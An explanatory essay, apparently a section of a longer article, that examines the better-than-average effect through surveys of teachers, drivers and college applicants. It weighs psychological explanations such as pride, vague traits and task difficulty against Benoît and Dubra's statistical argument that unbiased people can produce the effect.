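### Satisfied teachers and confident drivers

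Cross was more interested in the consequences of high self-ratings than in their causes. She thought that teachers who considered themselves good would see little reason to change. Kanuka and colleagues report that she also found most teachers knew few ways to improve beyond preparing longer, updating their material, exploring the subject with students, teaching smaller classes and getting better equipment. She expected new approaches to come only around 2001, when younger teachers would have replaced those hired in the 1960s.

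The next generation of teachers rated themselves at least as highly, so the ratings were not peculiar to people hired in the 1960s. The Canadian answers also cast doubt on Cross's link between teachers' satisfaction with their teaching and indifference to improving it. At Alberta 39% of teachers considered expert-run workshops very or extremely important for improving teaching, and at Mount Royal 51% did, compared with 30% in Nebraska. These figures cover whole universities, so they don't show whether the most satisfied teachers wanted workshops, but a teacher can believe she is in the top quarter and still want to get better.

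Svenson suggested two causes. The first was availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Most drivers seldom crash, so they have few bad memories to draw on when they judge their own driving. The second was that people know too little about how others drive. He worried that drivers who think they are safer than others will ignore safety campaigns because they assume the advice is meant for someone else.

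He did not test any of this. Preston and Harris's interviews with injured drivers count against the first idea, because these drivers had a crash fresh in mind and still rated themselves as highly as drivers with clean records. Ignorance of other drivers explains why people guess wrongly, but not why they guess too high. Someone who knows nothing about the other people in a room, and knows of nothing unusual about himself, should choose the middle of the scale.

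### Pride and useful illusions

Myers attributed the effect to self-serving bias, which he connected with pride. This would explain his rule that the effect is stronger for subjective and socially valued qualities, since flattering oneself is most rewarding when others value the quality and safest when nobody can measure it. The College Board's result for getting along with others fits this explanation well. However, people also have the least information about subjective qualities, so the same pattern could come from ignorance. Students may also have exaggerated to admissions offices without believing what they wrote.

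In *Illusion and Well-Being* (1988), Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued that an overly positive view of oneself is normal in healthy people and helps them to be happy, care about others and work productively. They considered such views illusions partly because, they wrote, it is "logically impossible for most people to be better than average". This is true if "average" means the median, but it doesn't show which people are wrong. Happy, productive people who say they get along with others unusually well may have a helpful illusion, or they may be right.

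### Vague traits

In 1989 David Dunning, Judith Meyerowitz and Amy Holzberg proposed that people define a vague trait in whatever way suits them. They found that students ranked themselves higher on good traits that can describe many kinds of behaviour, such as "sensitive" and "idealistic", than on clearer ones, such as "thrifty" and "well-read". When the researchers limited the criteria students could use to judge themselves, the ratings became less flattering.

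Dunning and colleagues later cited Cross's survey as an example of the inflated self-views that such definitions produce. The Nebraska teachers did have different ideas of their job. When asked what best described a teacher's role, 33% chose someone who explores the subject with students, 25% someone who manages learning activities and 19% someone who provides information. A clear lecturer and a good discussion partner could each be in the top quarter by their own standards.

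But if the teachers judged themselves by different standards, it is hard to say that they were wrong, because their high ratings do not contradict each other. Dunning's explanation therefore weakens the evidence for the error it was supposed to explain, unless the teachers knew that the question referred to one common standard.

### Below average at hard things

In 1999 Justin Kruger reported a pattern that vanity cannot easily explain. He asked students to rank themselves against their classmates at eight skills, four that people generally find easy and four they find hard. The table gives the average percentile ranks they claimed, as reported in *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty* (Korbmacher, Kwan and Feldman, 2022).

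| Easier skill | Average rank claimed | Harder skill | Average rank claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 65.4 | Telling jokes | 46.5 |
| Riding a bicycle | 64.0 | Playing chess | 27.8 |
| Saving money | 61.5 | Juggling | 26.5 |
| Using a mouse | 58.8 | Programming | 24.8 |

Kruger argued that people start from their own ability and do not allow enough for everyone else's. A student who can ride a bicycle thinks she is good at it and forgets that nearly all her classmates can too, while a student who cannot juggle forgets that his classmates can't either. In support, Kruger found that students' opinions of their own ability predicted the ranks they claimed much better than their opinions of their classmates' ability did.

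That evidence is weaker than it looks. Moore points out in *When good = better than average* (2007) that if everyone has roughly the same idea of how good the group is, that idea cannot predict differences between their answers, however much weight they give it.

The pattern appeared again when Korbmacher and colleagues repeated the study with 756 Americans online. They gave some participants easier or harder versions of the same skills, such as juggling two balls or four. People ranked themselves above average on the easier versions and below average on the harder ones. Participants found both versions less vague than Kruger's original wording, so vagueness cannot explain why the ranks moved in opposite directions.

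People protecting their self-esteem would probably not say they were in the bottom quarter at programming, though perhaps they don't mind being bad at it. Vanity may still add to the effect for qualities people care about. Korbmacher and colleagues cite a study in which prisoners rated themselves above people outside prison on most socially desirable traits, which the difficulty of a task does not obviously explain.

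Moore had a simpler explanation for the difference between easy and hard tasks. He thought people confuse being good at something with being better than others, especially when the response scale is vague. In his first experiment, 139 students took either an easy or a hard trivia quiz with ten questions. They got about nine questions right on the easy quiz and about two on the hard one. He then gave them accurate information about their results, such as their score, and asked them to compare themselves with everyone who had taken the same quiz.

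On a seven-point scale with "average" at 4, the easy group rated themselves 4.96 on average and the hard group 3.30. When the same students were asked what percentage of people had scored below them, the easy group's average answer was 58.8% and the hard group's was 39.7%. The difficulty of the quiz accounted for 29% of the variation in ratings on the vague seven-point scale, but 14% of the variation in the percentage answers. The students had the same information for both questions, so the wording must have caused some of the difference.

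Cross's scale made this confusion likely by putting "good" next to "upper half". Svenson's percentile bands should have reduced it, but the students in Moore's easy group still ranked themselves well above 50 on average.

### How unbiased people can produce the effect

In *Apparent Overconfidence* (2011), Benoît and Dubra questioned the assumption that a psychological explanation is needed when most people rate themselves above average. In an earlier version of the argument, *Overconfidence?* (2007), they gave an example with three equally common types of driver. In a given period, bad drivers have an 80% chance of causing an accident, middling drivers 40% and good drivers none. At first, nobody knows which type they are.

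In a hypothetical group of fifteen drivers, five are good, five are middling and five are bad. On average, four of the bad drivers and two of the middling ones will cause an accident. That leaves nine drivers without one: five good, three middling and one bad. If a driver knows only that she has not caused an accident, her chance of being a good driver is 5 in 9, or about 56%, so she can reasonably say she is probably in the top third. All nine drivers can say the same, so 60% of the group can place themselves in the top third.

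Four of the nine are wrong about their rank, but none of them has reasoned badly, a distinction that most earlier writers missed. If Svenson's students all meant the same thing by good driving, many of them were still wrong about their rank. But Benoît and Dubra show that people with limited information can make mistakes that all go in the same direction, without vanity or any other bias.

The argument also explains Kruger's pattern. Most people succeed at easy tasks, which gives them some evidence of being better than others, and fail at hard ones, which gives them some evidence of being worse.

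### How far the argument goes

Some sets of answers cannot come from unbiased people. Suppose that a share *x* of a group place themselves in the top share *p*, and that each person reports her median guess, the rank that she thinks she is as likely to be above as below. Anyone whose median guess is in the top *p* must give herself at least a 50% chance of being there. Even if everyone else gives herself no chance, the average across the whole group is at least *x* ÷ 2.

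If people's beliefs are right on average, this figure must equal *p*, because that is the share who really are in the top *p*. So:

*x* ÷ 2 ≤ *p*, and therefore *x* ≤ 2*p*

The number of people who claim a place at the top can be at most twice the number of places. In the example, up to two-thirds of the drivers could have claimed to be in the top third. Benoît and Dubra derive the same limit for scales like Svenson's. The version of their theorem quoted in *Testing for Overconfidence Statistically* (Jin and Okui, 2018) differs only in requiring the number of people to be strictly less than twice the number of places.

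For the top half, the limit is 100%, so nearly everyone can claim to be in it without bias. Suppose two of 100 drivers have crashes so bad that they must belong to the worse half. The other 98 include all 50 of the better drivers, so each of them has a 51% chance of being in the better half. But this many people can claim the top half without bias only if they are this unsure. If everyone who claimed it were 80% confident, no more than 62.5% could do so without bias. None of the three surveys asked people how confident they were.

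The limit also depends on people knowing how skill is distributed in the group, learning correctly from experience, agreeing on what the trait means and comparing themselves with a group that they fairly represent. It is also loose, because it allows for some strange experiences. Benoît and Dubra show that if better drivers tend to have better experiences, as one would expect, unbiased people could not give some of the answers within the limit. For example, they could not place themselves almost evenly in the top two quarters, with almost nobody in the bottom two.

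The assumption about median guesses matters most. Some people might instead average the skill levels they think they could have and report where that average would rank. Suppose one singer in ten will earn a million dollars and the rest nothing. A singer with no idea of her prospects expects $100,000 on average, which is more than nine out of ten singers will earn. Benoît and Dubra prove that if people answer this way, almost any set of ranks is compatible with unbiased beliefs.

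People might instead answer with the average of the percentile ranks they think possible. Unbiased answers would then have to average about 50, which is a much stricter test. Even the Swedish students would fail it, since they ranked themselves at about 64 on average for safety and 59 for skill, if each answer is counted as the middle of its band.

Bets can remove this ambiguity. Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013), in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, let volunteers choose between a 50% chance of $10 and a bet that paid $10 if they scored in the top 30% on an easy quiz. Someone who prefers to bet on the quiz must think she has at least an even chance of scoring that well, so no more than 60% should choose it if people judge themselves without bias. Their two experiments, each with several tests of this kind, both found real bias, though not on every test.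 They also list two earlier studies that found bias by sound methods and two that found none.

### The surveys against the limit

Every share of respondents who placed themselves in the top half in the three surveys is within the limit, including Cross's 94%. The claims to higher ranks are more informative.

| Who claimed what | Share who claimed it | Limit for unbiased people |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholm students: safest 30% | 51% | 60% |
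| Stockholm students: most skilful 30% | 40% | 60% |
| Oregon students: safest 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Oregon students: most skilful 20% | 46% | 40% |
| Nebraska teachers: top 25% | 68% | 50% |
| US applicants, getting along with others: top 10% | 60% | 20% |
| US applicants, getting along with others: top 1% | 25% | 2% |

The Swedes' answers stay within the limit at every point on the scale. If they reported median guesses, their answers can't show that they were biased, though they may still have been.

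On skill, 19 of the 41 American students put themselves in the top fifth, only three more than the limit of 16. Jin and Okui calculated that chance would produce an excess like this more than half the time. On safety, 24 of the 40 students put themselves in the top fifth, where the limit is also 16. Jin and Okui put the probability of such answers arising by chance at between 1.5% and 3%, depending on the test, though one of their three tests gives 6.4% without a refinement that makes it more sensitive.

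The larger American replication by Koppel and colleagues had a similar result. Of the 413 drivers who rated their safety on the ten-band scale, 47% placed themselves in the top fifth and 71% in the top 30%, where the limits are 40% and 60%. The excess over the 60% limit is far too large to be chance. For skill, the figures were 35%, which is within the limit, and 61%, which is barely above it. An unusually safe sample could explain some of the excess on safety here, but not in Oregon, where the students compared themselves with the others in the room.

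The vagueness of "safe" could explain the result. Each definition has its own top fifth, so two definitions raise the limit from 20% to 40%, and three raise it to 60%. The 60% in Oregon would then be possible if students each judged safety by their own strength, such as care or quick reactions. Moore notes that Svenson never told his students how to evaluate driving ability.

Sampling error is not a serious problem for Cross's survey. Even if only 100 teachers had replied, chance would very rarely turn 50% into 68%. But a modest difference in who replied could make half of the claims to be in the top quarter correct. For half to be correct, 34% of those who replied would have to belong in the top quarter, which would happen if the best quarter of the faculty were about one and a half times as likely to reply as the rest. Two definitions of good teaching would also account for the excess over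 25%, without any difference in who replied.

In the Canadian repeat, the Alberta teachers who claimed to be in the top quarter made up 50% of everyone invited, which is exactly the limit. They could all have been unbiased only if almost nobody who ignored the email would have made the same claim. The figure at Mount Royal was lower, so more of the people who ignored the email there could have made the claim without bias.

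With 829,000 answers, the College Board's figures have almost no sampling error, but the applicants were not typical of their age group. If they compared themselves with all four million Americans of their age, up to 800,000 people could have claimed the top tenth without bias. About 497,000 applicants claimed it, which they could have done without bias if most of the young people with grounds for the claim applied to college.

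The claims to be in the top hundredth are harder to explain. At most 80,000 people in the age group could have made that claim without bias, but about 207,000 applicants did. If applicants understood "getting along with others" in three different ways, the limit would rise to 240,000. Even then, the applicants would have to include nearly everyone in the country who could make the claim, and each would have to think it only slightly more likely to be true than false. It is much easier to believe that many applicants were overrating themselves or trying to impress the colleges.
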